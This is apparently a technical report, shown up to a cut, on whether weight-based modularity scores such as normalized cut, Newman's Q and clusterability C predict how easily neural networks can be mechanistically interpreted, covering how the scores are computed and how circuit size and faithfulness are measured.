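# Do modularity scores of neural networks predict how well the networks can be interpreted?

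## The question and the terms it needs

A structural modularity score is computed from the weights of a trained neural network and measures how well its neurons divide into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections outside. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what algorithms a trained network has learned and which internal parts carry them out. Researchers proposed the scores partly because they hoped that networks that divide well would be easier to understand. The question is whether a good score, computed before anyone has studied a network, predicts better interpretability results when someone does.

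In practice the question comes up when a team has ten trained networks that do a task about equally well, but time to analyze only one. The analysis is slow, and even automated methods use a lot of computation. For that reason, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, measured circuit sizes only on their simpler models. A score computed from the weights takes much less computation, because it doesn't require collecting data or running the network. The team could compute it for all ten networks and start with the highest-scoring one, but this would be better than choosing at random only if the score roughly ranked the networks by how well they can be interpreted.

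### From a network to a graph

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's outputs are good enough. The weights then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

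*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) turns a network's weights into a graph, using a method that later papers have adapted. Each neuron is a node, and each weight connecting neurons in adjacent layers is an edge whose strength is the weight's absolute value. An algorithm then looks for a way to divide the nodes into groups that cuts little edge weight. Clusterability is the degree to which a network splits into groups with strong internal and weak external connections. The usual score for it is the normalized cut, or n-cut, which is low when little of each group's edge weight leaves the group. Relative clusterability compares a network's n-cut with the n-cuts of copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer.

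For example, suppose neurons A and B both feed neurons C and D. If the weights from A to C and from B to D are both 5 and the other two weights are 0.1, the network is clusterable, because grouping A with C and B with D leaves only about 2% of the edge weight between the groups. If all four weights are equal, the network isn't clusterable, because every way of splitting the neurons into pairs leaves at least half of the weight between the groups.

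The graph records which neurons are connected and the size of each weight, but it omits the weights' signs, the biases, the nonlinear functions and any information about the inputs the network actually receives. A large weight leading out of a neuron that is inactive on all realistic inputs therefore still counts in full, although it never affects the network's output on those inputs.

A modularity score also doesn't measure what the groups are for. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), the forerunner of the paper by Filan and colleagues, quotes a dictionary entry in which a module typically performs a specified function, but then defines a graph measure with no such requirement. This report therefore uses a separate term, functional specialization, for the degree to which a group of neurons, or a subspace of activations (a set of directions in the space of all activation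 patterns), serves one task and not others. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), which applies these ideas to networks that learn by reward, also distinguishes structure from function and says that interpretability needs functional modularity as well.

### What interpretability work produces

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: decomposing it into simpler parts, describing what each part does, and checking the descriptions. They count something as understood only if one can use the knowledge to predict the network's behavior or reach some other practical goal with it. Decomposition is already hard, because individual neurons tend to respond to several kinds of feature, attention heads (the units with which language models move information between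 words) have the same problem, and whole layers are too coarse. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) likewise observes that these obvious parts often don't correspond to meaningful roles. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from attempts to find better parts.

The basic experimental tool is ablation, which means removing or overwriting part of a network's activity to see what depends on it. Golechha and colleagues switch off one group of neurons to learn whether a task needs it. They also switch off all the other groups to learn whether that one is enough by itself.

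A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers claim carries out one behavior, such as recognizing pictures of trucks. Researchers often find circuits by pruning, which means deleting connections while preserving the behavior. The effective circuit size is the share of the network's parameters that remains after pruning. A smaller circuit gives the analyst less to examine, but even a circuit of twenty connections can be hard to understand.

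Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or decomposition reproduces the original network's behavior. Measuring it guards against explanations that are simple but wrong, since a very small circuit is easy to produce if its output doesn't have to match the network's.

Superposition occurs when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, where a feature is some property of the input that the network represents. A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones it can hold grows exponentially with *n*. A layer can therefore give each feature its own direction with only a little interference between them, and every neuron then takes part in representing many features.

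A sparse dictionary is a set of directions, a few of which combine at a time to reconstruct a layer's activations. Researchers usually learn one by training a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, to reconstruct the activations with as few active directions as possible. When this works, the dictionary has separate entries for the features that superposition had mixed together.

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of it to a small language model with 67 million parameters. In this version, the components add up to the original weights, any one input needs only a few of them, and ablating any combination of the rest should not degrade the output. A component need not correspond to a single neuron or attention head, and many of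 those found in attention layers span several heads.

The word "faithfulness" has a second use in this last line of work. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier method of the same family, it means only that the components sum to the original parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues call this "parameter faithfulness" and use "mechanistic faithfulness" for the stronger requirement about ablations. In this report, "faithfulness" without an adjective means the match in behavior.

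### Why anyone expects a link

Bushnaq and colleagues say that reverse engineering requires simpler parts that one can study in relative isolation. Similarly, Filan and colleagues argue that an analyst can inspect the function of each module and then combine the findings into an account of the whole system.

Dividing a network into modules could greatly reduce the work of interpreting it. Among 100 neurons, there are 4,950 pairs that might interact. If the neurons form ten groups of ten with no interaction between groups, only 450 pairs remain. The reduction is far larger for a search through possible subnetworks, because 100 neurons have 2<sup>100</sup> subsets, while ten groups of ten, searched one at a time, have about 10,000 in total. These figures are an upper limit on the reduction, since real networks never separate so completely and real searches don't try every subset. Modularity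 still seems to make the work easier, but Golechha and colleagues state that interpreting modules in isolation is feasible only if the interaction between them is minimal.

The early papers state the benefit as a hope. Filan and colleagues write that understanding clusterability "will hopefully render" the inner workings of networks more interpretable. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) train networks with a penalty on long connections so that modules form. In *Seeing is Believing*, they write that interpretability "may become much easier" if a network decomposes into smaller modules. This is reasonable for papers that mainly aimed to measure or produce modularity, but it means the link to interpretability entered the literature as a motivation.

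The argument also relies on an unstated premise that groups of neurons with weak weights between them have separate functions. An analyst who studies such a group by itself assumes three things that a low n-cut doesn't guarantee: that little of importance passes between the group and the rest of the network, that the group therefore does its own job, and that a person could describe that job.

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, built small networks out of two modules, each of which received its own handwritten digit, and varied the number of connections between them. The task strongly favored specialization, since each module could recognize its own digit and needed only roughly one bit of information from the other. Yet networks that scored above 0.4 on a standard graph measure of modularity, which can reach at most 0.5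 in this design, still showed only weak functional specialization. Specialization rose sharply only when almost no connections between the modules were left. We can't infer from these toy networks how often high modularity comes without strong specialization in large ones. But the results show that it isn't safe to assume the two go together, because a few connections can carry all the information one module needs from the other.

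The premise can also fail in the opposite direction, when functions are separate but no grouping of neurons reveals it. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for double dissociation, a standard from neuroscience meaning that ablating one part harms task A and spares task B, while ablating another part does the reverse. In one kind of recurrent network (a network that feeds its activations back into itself), sorting neurons by task gave a score of 0.00 on their index of double dissociation. Allowing the parts to be subspaces instead of groups of neurons raised the score for the same two tasks to 0.47. The two computations were separable, but each was spread across the whole population of neurons. This shows that sorting neurons into groups, which is all that a weight-based score evaluates, can miss the separation an analyst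 cares about. It doesn't show that such a network would get a poor n-cut, because Saha and colleagues worked on activations and computed no weight graph.

The choice of unit matters for the outcomes as well. Researchers developed sparse dictionaries and parameter decompositions largely because neurons are poor units, and both methods look for parts that are spread across neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network is modular, by which they mean that it has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. A network could be modular in that sense without being at all modular as a graph of neurons.

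### Three claims that run together

People who say that modularity helps interpretability may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often gets credited to another.

The *matching claim* is that the clusters in a single network's weights correspond to functions. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* by comparing clusters with random groups of neurons of the same size from the same layer. The clusters were disproportionately likely to be important, meaning that performance dropped when the researchers removed them, although they were not always more important on average. This modestly supports the claim, but the study compared groups of neurons within a network, so it doesn't help a team choose between networks.

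The *training claim* is that training a network to be modular makes it easier to interpret. Golechha and colleagues added a reward for clusterability to the training of an image classifier and found that the ordinary version's effective circuits had about 61% more parameters on average than the modular version's. In principle, modular training could also make a network harder to interpret. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) lists among its hypotheses both that modular training narrows the search for circuits and that it hampers the search by distorting the network. The training claim compares two ways of training, and changing the training method alters much besides the modularity score.

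The team needs the *ranking claim*, which is the only one about prediction. The claim is that, across many networks, those with better modularity scores should later turn out to have smaller and more faithful circuits, more faithful decompositions or better sparse dictionaries.

Any of the three claims can be true while the others are false. If the clusters match functions in all ten networks, whatever their scores, the matching claim holds but the score is useless for choosing between networks. If a modular training recipe works because it drives most weights to zero, two networks from that recipe could have quite different scores and be equally easy to read. The training claim would then hold and the ranking claim would fail. The ranking claim could also hold even if the clusters corresponded to nothing. Filan and colleagues found that pruning often lowers n-cut, and heavily pruned networks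 might have small circuits simply because they have few connections left. The score would then rank networks correctly, but the team could have counted the non-zero weights instead of clustering.

The ranking claim asserts that modularity scores have predictive validity. Psychologists who design tests use this term for the degree to which a score predicts an outcome measured later and independently, as when an entrance exam predicts grades. If researchers train a network to form four clusters and then measure success by how well those same clusters split up the work, the outcome is not fully independent, because it partly measures the score again. Effective circuit size is a better outcome to use, since the pruning that produces it can ignore the clusters. As of October 2026, no direct test of the ranking claim has turned up that compares scores from many networks with outcomes of this kind.

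## How modularity scores are computed and what moves them

To test or use the ranking claim, a team needs one modularity score for each network. Researchers have proposed several ways to compute this score, and different methods can rank the same two networks in different orders. Some of these differences come from choices unrelated to how the networks work.

### The normalized cut, step by step

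Filan and colleagues studied two kinds of image classifier. In multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), every neuron in one layer connects to every neuron in the next. Convolutional networks (CNNs) slide small filters across an image. The nodes in an MLP's graph are the input pixels, the outputs and the neurons, except neurons that pruning left with no connections. The nodes in a CNN's graph are channels, each the map that one filter produces. The weight of the edge between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights in the piece of filter that links them.

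Finding the grouping of neurons with the lowest possible n-cut is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently on large graphs. Filan and colleagues instead use an approximation called spectral clustering. Let A be the matrix of edge weights, and let D be the diagonal matrix of each neuron's degree, which is its total edge weight. The algorithm computes the *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, D<sup>−1</sup>(D − A). Each eigenvector holds one number per neuron, so every neuron gets *k* coordinates, and strongly connected neurons tend to end up close together. A standard method, k-means, then sorts the points into *k* groups. The researcher has to choose *k* in advance, and Filan and colleagues chose 12 for their main experiments.

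The n-cut of the resulting groups X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>k</sub> is

n-cut = W(X<sub>1</sub>, rest) / vol(X<sub>1</sub>) + … + W(X<sub>k</sub>, rest) / vol(X<sub>k</sub>)

Here W(X, rest) is the total weight of the edges that leave group X, and vol(X) is the sum of the degrees of its neurons. An edge inside a group counts twice in the volume, once for each end.

Suppose you pick one of the *k* groups at random, then pick one of the edge ends attached to it with probability proportional to the edge's weight. The n-cut divided by *k* is the probability that this edge leads out of the group. For randomly initialized MLPs, the n-cut was between 10.2 and 10.4, so the probability was about 86%. After training on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and pruning 90% of the weights, the average n-cut was 8.88, a probability of 74%. Networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches neurons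 off during training, reached 8.35 after pruning, a probability of 70%. These groups are far from isolated, and *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used four groups, describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic" in an absolute sense.

The last step is to compare the network with shuffled copies of itself. Any unevenness in the weights makes a graph easier to cut, so a low n-cut may reflect only a layer's mix of large and small weights. To check for this, Filan and colleagues make 50 shuffled copies, cluster each one and record its n-cut. They then report relative clusterability either as a p-value, based on how many copies have an n-cut at least as low as the original's, or as a Z-score, which is how many standard deviations the original's n-cut is from the copies' average. With 50 copies, every network whose n-cut is lower than all of its copies' gets the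 lowest possible p-value, just under 0.02, so only the Z-score can rank these networks.

### Modularity Q and the clusterability measure C

Network scientists more often use Newman's modularity, Q, which *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) writes out for weighted graphs. If W is the total edge weight, each group contributes

(edge weight inside the group) / W − (volume of the group / 2W)<sup>2</sup>

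and Q is the sum of these contributions. The first term is the share of all edge weight that lies inside the group. The second is the share one would expect if every node kept its total weight but had random partners. Q is therefore zero when the grouping is no better than chance. Researchers usually search for the grouping with the Louvain algorithm, which moves nodes between groups as long as Q rises. It finds the number of groups by itself, so nobody has to choose *k*.

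The random baseline in Q fits layered networks poorly because it assigns some expected weight to every pair of neurons, including pairs in the same layer, which the architecture never connects. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* reports that Louvain groups in its small networks did not extend across enough layers, partly because each input feeds so many neurons. The paper instead proposes a score called isolation, which is the weight inside a group divided by the sum of that weight and the weight crossing the group's boundary, averaged over the groups. It also adds a second search step that merges neighboring groups. This raised average isolation by 16.8% on the same trained networks, so a reported score depends on the search as well as the network.

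*Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) warns that Q's baseline can lead to reports of modules in seemingly non-modular networks. The baseline is the expected value for one fixed grouping, but the algorithm searches an enormous number of groupings and keeps the best. Even a random graph has some grouping that scores above that value, so a positive Q isn't by itself evidence of structure. Filan and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem because the shuffled copies go through the same search.

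Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, wanted a score they could also use as a training goal. Their measure C applies to a single weight matrix:

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

With *k* groups of equal size, C is about 1/*k* by chance and 1 when no connections cross between groups. Squaring the weights makes large ones matter more, and C is differentiable, so gradient descent can increase it. The paper sets Q aside partly on the grounds that Q assumes edges are either present or absent. That isn't a strong reason, since the weighted form of Q is standard. Unlike n-cut, which is compared with shuffled networks, C has no baseline except 1/*k*, which doesn't account for how uneven the weights are.

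### Changing the score without changing the function

For example, a layer might have two inputs, a and b, and two hidden neurons, c and d. The weights a–c and b–d are 3, and the weights a–d and b–c are 1. The natural groups are {a, c} and {b, d}. The weights between the groups add up to 2, and each group has a volume of 8, so the n-cut is 2/8 + 2/8 = 0.5. The squared weights inside the groups add up to 18, out of a total of 20 for the layer, so C is 0.9.

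Now suppose the neurons use ReLU, a common nonlinear function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. We can then multiply c's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the function the network computes. c's activation becomes ten times larger on every input, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. But on this layer the weight a–c is now 30 and b–c is 10. The weight leaving each group is 11, and the volumes are 71 and 17, so the n-cut is 11/71 + 11/17, or about 0.80. No other split of the four neurons gives a lower value.

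| Score on this layer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| n-cut (lower means more clusterable) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Q | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Isolation | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 |

C stays the same in this example only because both hidden neurons receive 90% of their squared incoming weight from their own group, so it makes no difference which of them counts more in the total. If the weight b–c were 2 instead of 1, the same rescaling would lower C from 0.78 to 0.69.

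Comparing the layer with shuffled versions of itself doesn't solve the problem either. Before the rescaling, the layer's n-cut is 0.50, well below the average of 0.88 over all arrangements of its four weights. Afterwards it is 0.80, above the new average of 0.69, so the layer has gone from more clusterable than its average shuffle to less clusterable. The graph of a full network would also include c's outgoing weights, which are now smaller, so the size of the effect would differ, but there is no reason to expect the changes to cancel.

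The rescaling changes the modularity score without changing the interpretability it is supposed to predict. Ablating any neuron or connection has the same effect as before, so the same circuits exist, with the same sizes and faithfulness.

When Filan and colleagues trained networks with a penalty that rewards clusterability, they expected training to increase measured clusterability through such rescalings, which they say do not make a network more modular "in any real sense". So after every training step they rescaled each hidden neuron to give its incoming weights and bias a fixed overall size. This would make the two versions in the example identical. They describe this step only for training with the penalty, not for scoring their other MLPs. Ordinary training probably doesn't rescale single neurons by a factor of ten, so the real distortion may be much smaller than in the example. It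 would be easy to measure by rescaling the neurons of a trained network at random and seeing how far its score moves.

*Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (Karasan, 2026) argues more generally that a statistic meant to describe a model's function must not change when the model's internal coordinates change but its function doesn't. Karasan counted the components of a language model's activations that stand out from a random baseline, which is made by permuting the values of each coordinate separately. Rotating the coordinates left the models' outputs unchanged, yet in one controlled comparison it changed the count in 1,141 of 1,200 cases. The count isn't a modularity score, but its baseline depends on the coordinates, as a baseline made by shuffling weights does.

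### What moved the score in the 2021 experiments

The experiments of Filan and colleagues are now more than five years old and cover only image classifiers. They remain useful because they varied the training method, task and architecture while using the same score.

Pruning and dropout had the clearest effects in MLPs. On MNIST, pruning lowered the average n-cut from 10.02 to 8.88, and pruning together with dropout lowered it to 8.35. Shuffled copies of the dropout networks averaged 9.25, so the decrease didn't come only from having fewer weights. Dropout could plausibly have raised the n-cut instead, since it encourages neurons to draw on many others rather than rely on a few. In small CNNs, though, pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

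Penalties on large weights had inconsistent effects. The L2 penalty, which acts on squared weights, left unpruned MLPs on MNIST less clusterable than their average shuffle (an n-cut of 9.64 against 9.39), but it made small CNNs on the same data much more clusterable (8.05 against 10.25). After pruning, MLPs trained with the L1 penalty, which acts on absolute weights, had an average n-cut of 10.06, close to that of an untrained network, while their shuffles averaged 2.72. The L1 penalty probably leaves a few large weights that meet at a few neurons, and shuffling scatters them into small separate pieces that are easy to cut apart. The shuffles keep each layer's weights but not each neuron's total, whereas the baseline in Q keeps the totals, so the two baselines test for different things.

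The task also affected the relative score, which is a point in that score's favor. In one experiment, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A network can process the two halves separately until the end. In the control condition, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the n-cut was 0.72 below the shuffles' average on the addition task, but only 0.11 below in the control condition. The same experiment with pictures of clothing gave a smaller difference in the same direction, 0.41 against 0.35, but there the absolute n-cut was slightly worse on the separable task. Contrary to another prediction, networks trained on a mixture of two unrelated datasets did not have lower n-cuts than networks trained on either dataset alone.

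Clusterability also depended on learning. When the images and labels were random and the dataset was too large to memorize, pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the random dataset was small enough to memorize, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than all 50 shuffles. So the relative score seems to reflect something that develops as a network fits its data, rather than a side effect of the training algorithm.

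Some very low scores were artifacts. Certain networks trained with the L2 penalty had n-cuts near zero, apparently because small groups of neurons had become disconnected from the rest. The formula gives every group equal weight regardless of size, so a network with eleven tiny disconnected groups and a twelfth containing the whole working network would have an n-cut of exactly zero, the best possible score. Filan and colleagues retrained such networks until the n-cut was clearly above zero. This made sense for describing typical networks, but a team ranking finished networks can't retrain them, so a degenerate network would rank first.

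Setting *k*, the number of groups, to two changed the conclusions. For pruned MNIST networks without dropout, the share of edge weight leaving a group was 50% with four groups, 65% with seven and 71% with ten. At each of these settings, most or all of the networks were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffles. With two groups, the share fell to 17%, but none of the 40 networks tested on MNIST and the clothing images was significantly more clusterable than its shuffles.

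The layer sizes may explain this. These networks have 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 256 neurons and ten outputs. If all weights were the same size, separating the inputs and first hidden layer from the later layers would give an n-cut of about 0.34. The trained networks averaged 0.333 and their shuffles 0.330. So the best split into two groups probably just separates early layers from late ones, and shuffling weights within layers doesn't change that split's n-cut. With twelve groups and only six layers, the algorithm has to divide at least some layers, so the score can reflect structure within them.

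### When the scores disagree

Architecture can dominate the absolute score in the same way. Filan and colleagues computed n-cuts for six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Inception-V3 had by far the lowest n-cut. They attribute this to its architecture, which is built from parallel branches. The last two columns in the table below are calculated from the values they report.

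| Network | n-cut | Shuffles' average | Difference | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 0.41 | 22 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 0.33 | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 0.61 | 2 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | 0.06 | about 57 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 0.06 | about 60 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 0.03 | 5 |

The ranking of the six networks depends on the measure, so a team could justify starting with almost any of them. Inception-V3 ranks first by n-cut and ResNet-18 ranks last, but the difference from the shuffles reverses those two positions. When that difference is expressed in standard deviations, the two larger ResNets lead and ResNet-18 is last again. The values for the two larger ResNets are rough because the reported spread of their shuffles is only 0.001.

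The conflict also appears when the architecture stays the same. In another experiment, Filan and colleagues trained ten small MLPs with their clusterability penalty and ten without. Before pruning, the penalized networks had an average n-cut of 8.93 and the ordinary ones 10.02, so the penalized networks were more clusterable in absolute terms. But shuffled copies of the penalized networks averaged 8.14, which means the trained networks were less clusterable than random rearrangements of their own weights. The ordinary networks were about level with their shuffles (10.02 against 10.04). The penalty had changed the sizes of the weights so much that almost any arrangement of them clustered well. After pruning, the penalized networks averaged 5.51 and their shuffles 6.31. Only these pruned results support Filan and colleagues' statement that penalized networks are more clusterable in both absolute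 and relative terms.

The relative score is better for finding out whether training arranged the weights in a modular way. But weak connections between groups may help an analyst however they came about, in which case the absolute score is the relevant one. Only comparing both scores with interpretability outcomes could show which is the better predictor.

Modularity scores vary randomly among networks trained the same way, which limits how well they can be used to compare networks. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, pruned MNIST networks had an average n-cut of 2.00 without dropout and 1.84 with it, and the standard deviation among networks trained the same way was at most 0.035. The difference between the two training methods is therefore easy to detect, but differences among networks trained by a single method are much smaller. Results were less consistent on CIFAR-10,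 a set of small color photographs. Of ten networks trained without dropout, one was more clusterable than all its shuffled versions and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. *On inference for modularity statistics in structured networks* (2024) notes that researchers often call one network "more modular" than another without estimating the uncertainty in their scores.

### Measurements on language models

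Since 2025, several papers have computed modularity scores for language models, but few of them use weights in the way Filan and colleagues did. Golechha and colleagues come closest. They computed C for Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters. It was 0.60 with two groups, where chance is 0.50. With four groups it was 0.24 and with eight 0.12, both slightly below chance. They found a similar value of about 0.6 for two groups in an image classifier, and concluded that ordinary training produces highly entangled networks. (Fine-tuning Pythia to increase C raised it above 0.94 at every *k* they tried.)

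Values below chance suggest a problem with the search, because a working clustering algorithm should do at least as well as random groups. The published algorithm groups a matrix's input neurons and output neurons in separate runs of k-means, and it includes no step that pairs the resulting groups. C counts a weight as inside a cluster only if both of its neurons are in groups with the same number. If the code doesn't pair the groups either, even a highly clusterable matrix could score near 1/*k*. The low values are therefore weak evidence about how clusterable Pythia is.

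*The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), which introduces a language model architecture modeled partly on the brain, also computes modularity from parameters. It reports that positive modularity appears in some of the model's parameter matrices during training. Its graph analysis keeps only entries above a threshold, which leaves 46,820 edges among 8,192 neurons, and a different threshold would give a different graph.

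Other studies use larger units than neurons. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* builds a graph of GPT-2's 144 attention heads and links two heads when it selects at least one of three channels of communication between them. The connected part of the graph has a Q of 0.283. Over ten runs of the Louvain algorithm with different random seeds, Q stayed between 0.264 and 0.285, but the groups varied more. On an index where 1 means identical groupings, the first run's grouping scored 0.84 on average against the others and 0.67 at worst. So two runs can have almost the same Q and still give an analyst noticeably different modules to study. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) traces modularity on graphs of attention heads in the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families, and finds that the structure of Llama 3.1 differs from that of the Qwen models.

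Two other papers cluster activity instead of weights. *Router Prior Bias* (2026) studies mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many subnetworks ("experts") and only a few run on any given word. It computes Q on graphs of which experts run together, keeping the strongest 10% of edges. It leaves the edge weights unnormalized because normalizing them would change the modularity. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) connects units whose activations correlate and finds between 6 and 87 groups per layer. Scores based on activity depend on the text researchers feed the model, so they aren't structural modularity scores in the sense used here.

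Small groups of neurons can matter in large models whatever the overall modularity score. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of at most 128 neurons, and found groups that passed its tests of necessity and sufficiency on 10.3% of new prompts. Saha and colleagues, however, found more modularity in subspaces than in groups of neurons, both in language models, including Pythia, and in their recurrent network. No measurement of n-cut against shuffled copies has turned up for any recent large language model, so it's unknown whether the 2021 findings extend to such models.

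### What has to be settled before a score can serve as a predictor

A team that wants to use a modularity score as a predictor has to fix how the score is computed before it sees any interpretability results. Otherwise it could try many versions and report the one that happened to work. The simplest choice to fix is *k*, the number of groups. Two groups is too few for layered networks like those of Filan and colleagues, and a ranking that changes between seven and twelve groups shouldn't be trusted much. The team also has to fix the clustering algorithm and the number of random starts. For the ImageNet networks, Filan and colleagues raised the number of k-means starts from 10 to 100 because the clustering had become less stable.

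Normalization is straightforward for ReLU networks, since giving every neuron's incoming weights the same overall size removes the freedom to rescale. Language models are harder to normalize. Karasan points out that in many of them, rotating the coordinates of the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer, and adjusting the neighboring weights to match, leaves the network's function unchanged. A score that treats those coordinates as nodes therefore has no single correct value. Using whole attention heads or experts as nodes avoids this problem but hides any structure inside them.

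Whether a network counts as modular depends on the null model. Fully shuffling a layer preserves its weights but not the pattern of missing connections that pruning creates. Filan and colleagues also tried shuffling only the non-zero weights, which preserves that pattern. These copies had lower n-cuts than the full shuffles, especially for dropout networks, so part of the apparent modularity came from which connections had survived. The trained networks they show still had lower n-cuts than the non-zero shuffles. The stricter comparison helps when using modularity to predict interpretability because it partly separates modularity from sparsity, which might itself make circuits small.

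Architecture is the hardest factor to deal with. Shuffling within layers keeps their layout, so it can subtract some of the architecture's contribution, but in the ImageNet results the ranking depends on how one subtracts it. It is safest to compare only networks with the same architecture, and to decide beforehand how to score networks with disconnected neurons. This suits the team with ten networks of one design, but nobody could use a score validated this way to judge whether Inception-V3 is easier to interpret than ResNet-50.

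## How the success of interpretability work is measured

Testing whether modularity scores predict interpretability requires a fixed way to compute the score and a measure of how well the interpretability work went on each network. Researchers have used many such measures, from the size of a circuit to how well people perform after reading the explanations. Improving one measure often worsens another, and several vary so much when repeated that no modularity score could predict them well.

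### Finding a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers first choose a behavior and a set of inputs that elicit it. In indirect object identification (IOI), a standard test case for language models, the model should complete "After Ann and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to" with "Ann". The researchers then treat the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, and whose edges carry the output of one node to another.

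Activation patching measures a node's importance by how much performance drops when researchers run the model on a normal input but replace the node's activation with a reference value. This value is often the node's activation on a corrupted input, such as the same sentence with three unrelated names. Path patching does the same for a single edge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how the ACDC algorithm uses path patching to prune a model automatically. It starts at the output and works backward, patching each edge and deleting it if the performance metric changes by less than a threshold. The remaining edges are the circuit, and its size is their share of all edges.

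ACDC is slow because it needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the importance of all edges at once. For each edge, it multiplies the difference between the normal and corrupted activations by the gradient, which is how strongly the metric responds to small changes in that activation. This takes two runs of the model and one gradient computation in total, but the estimate can be wrong where the response isn't linear. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which edges can be removed. According to Barez and colleagues, these usually find smaller circuits, but the learning process adds randomness. A circuit's size therefore depends on the search method, so comparisons between networks have to use the same method.

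### Measuring faithfulness

The usual measure of faithfulness on the IOI task is the share of the logit difference that the circuit recovers. A logit is the raw score for a possible next word, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Researchers ablate everything outside the circuit, subtract the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one, and compare the result with the full model's:

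logit difference recovered = 100% × (difference in the circuit) / (difference in the full model)

A value of 100% means that the circuit matches the model. A negative value means that the circuit scores the wrong name above the right one. Values can exceed 100%, but a circuit at 150% is as far from the model as one at 50%.

The original study of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 reported a faithfulness score of 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit with other reasonable kinds of ablation and got scores ranging from below 0% to above 100%. The score rose when they ablated edges instead of whole nodes, and fell when they ablated at every word position instead of only the positions the circuit specifies. The seven earlier papers they reviewed had all used different procedures.

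The order of averaging also matters. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. The 89% is close to 100% only because the circuit's errors on the two prompts partly cancel. Miller and colleagues found the same problem in the IOI circuit, which matches GPT-2 on average but not on many individual prompts.

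*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model give different outputs, so errors on different prompts can't cancel.

### Why size needs a fixed level of faithfulness

The full network is perfectly faithful to itself, and larger circuits are usually more faithful than smaller ones, so circuit sizes are comparable only at the same level of faithfulness. If network A has a circuit with 2% of its edges and 80% faithfulness, and network B has one with 5% of its edges and 95% faithfulness, we can't tell from these numbers which network is easier to interpret. Using the same ACDC threshold for both doesn't solve this, because the resulting circuits can still differ in faithfulness.

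The team should instead choose a level, such as 90%, adjust each network's threshold until its circuit reaches that level, and then compare circuit sizes. It should repeat this at other levels, because the network with the smaller circuit at one level may have the larger one at another. Network A might need fewer edges than network B to reach 80%, but many more to reach 95% if its last few cases depend on connections scattered throughout the network. The higher levels matter in practice because, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains only 60–80% of behavioral variance.

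The kind of ablation also affects which edges a circuit needs. Miller and colleagues show this on a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program instead of trained. One of its edges carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. The edge therefore looks unnecessary if researchers replace its activation with one from another input, because nothing changes. But if they set the activation to zero, the model loses the positions, so the edge is essential. The two methods produce different circuits, each correct for a slightly different task.

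These problems are less serious when ranking networks than when describing a single one. If a change of ablation method raised every network's circuit size by half, the ranking would stay the same. The IOI results come from a single network, so they can't show whether a change of method affects all networks equally.

### Scoring a dictionary and its explanations

Sparse dictionaries involve a similar trade-off. Their sparsity is the average number of directions active at a time, and their accuracy is usually measured by unexplained variance, the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance of the activations. Allowing more active directions reduces the error but gives the analyst more to read for each input.

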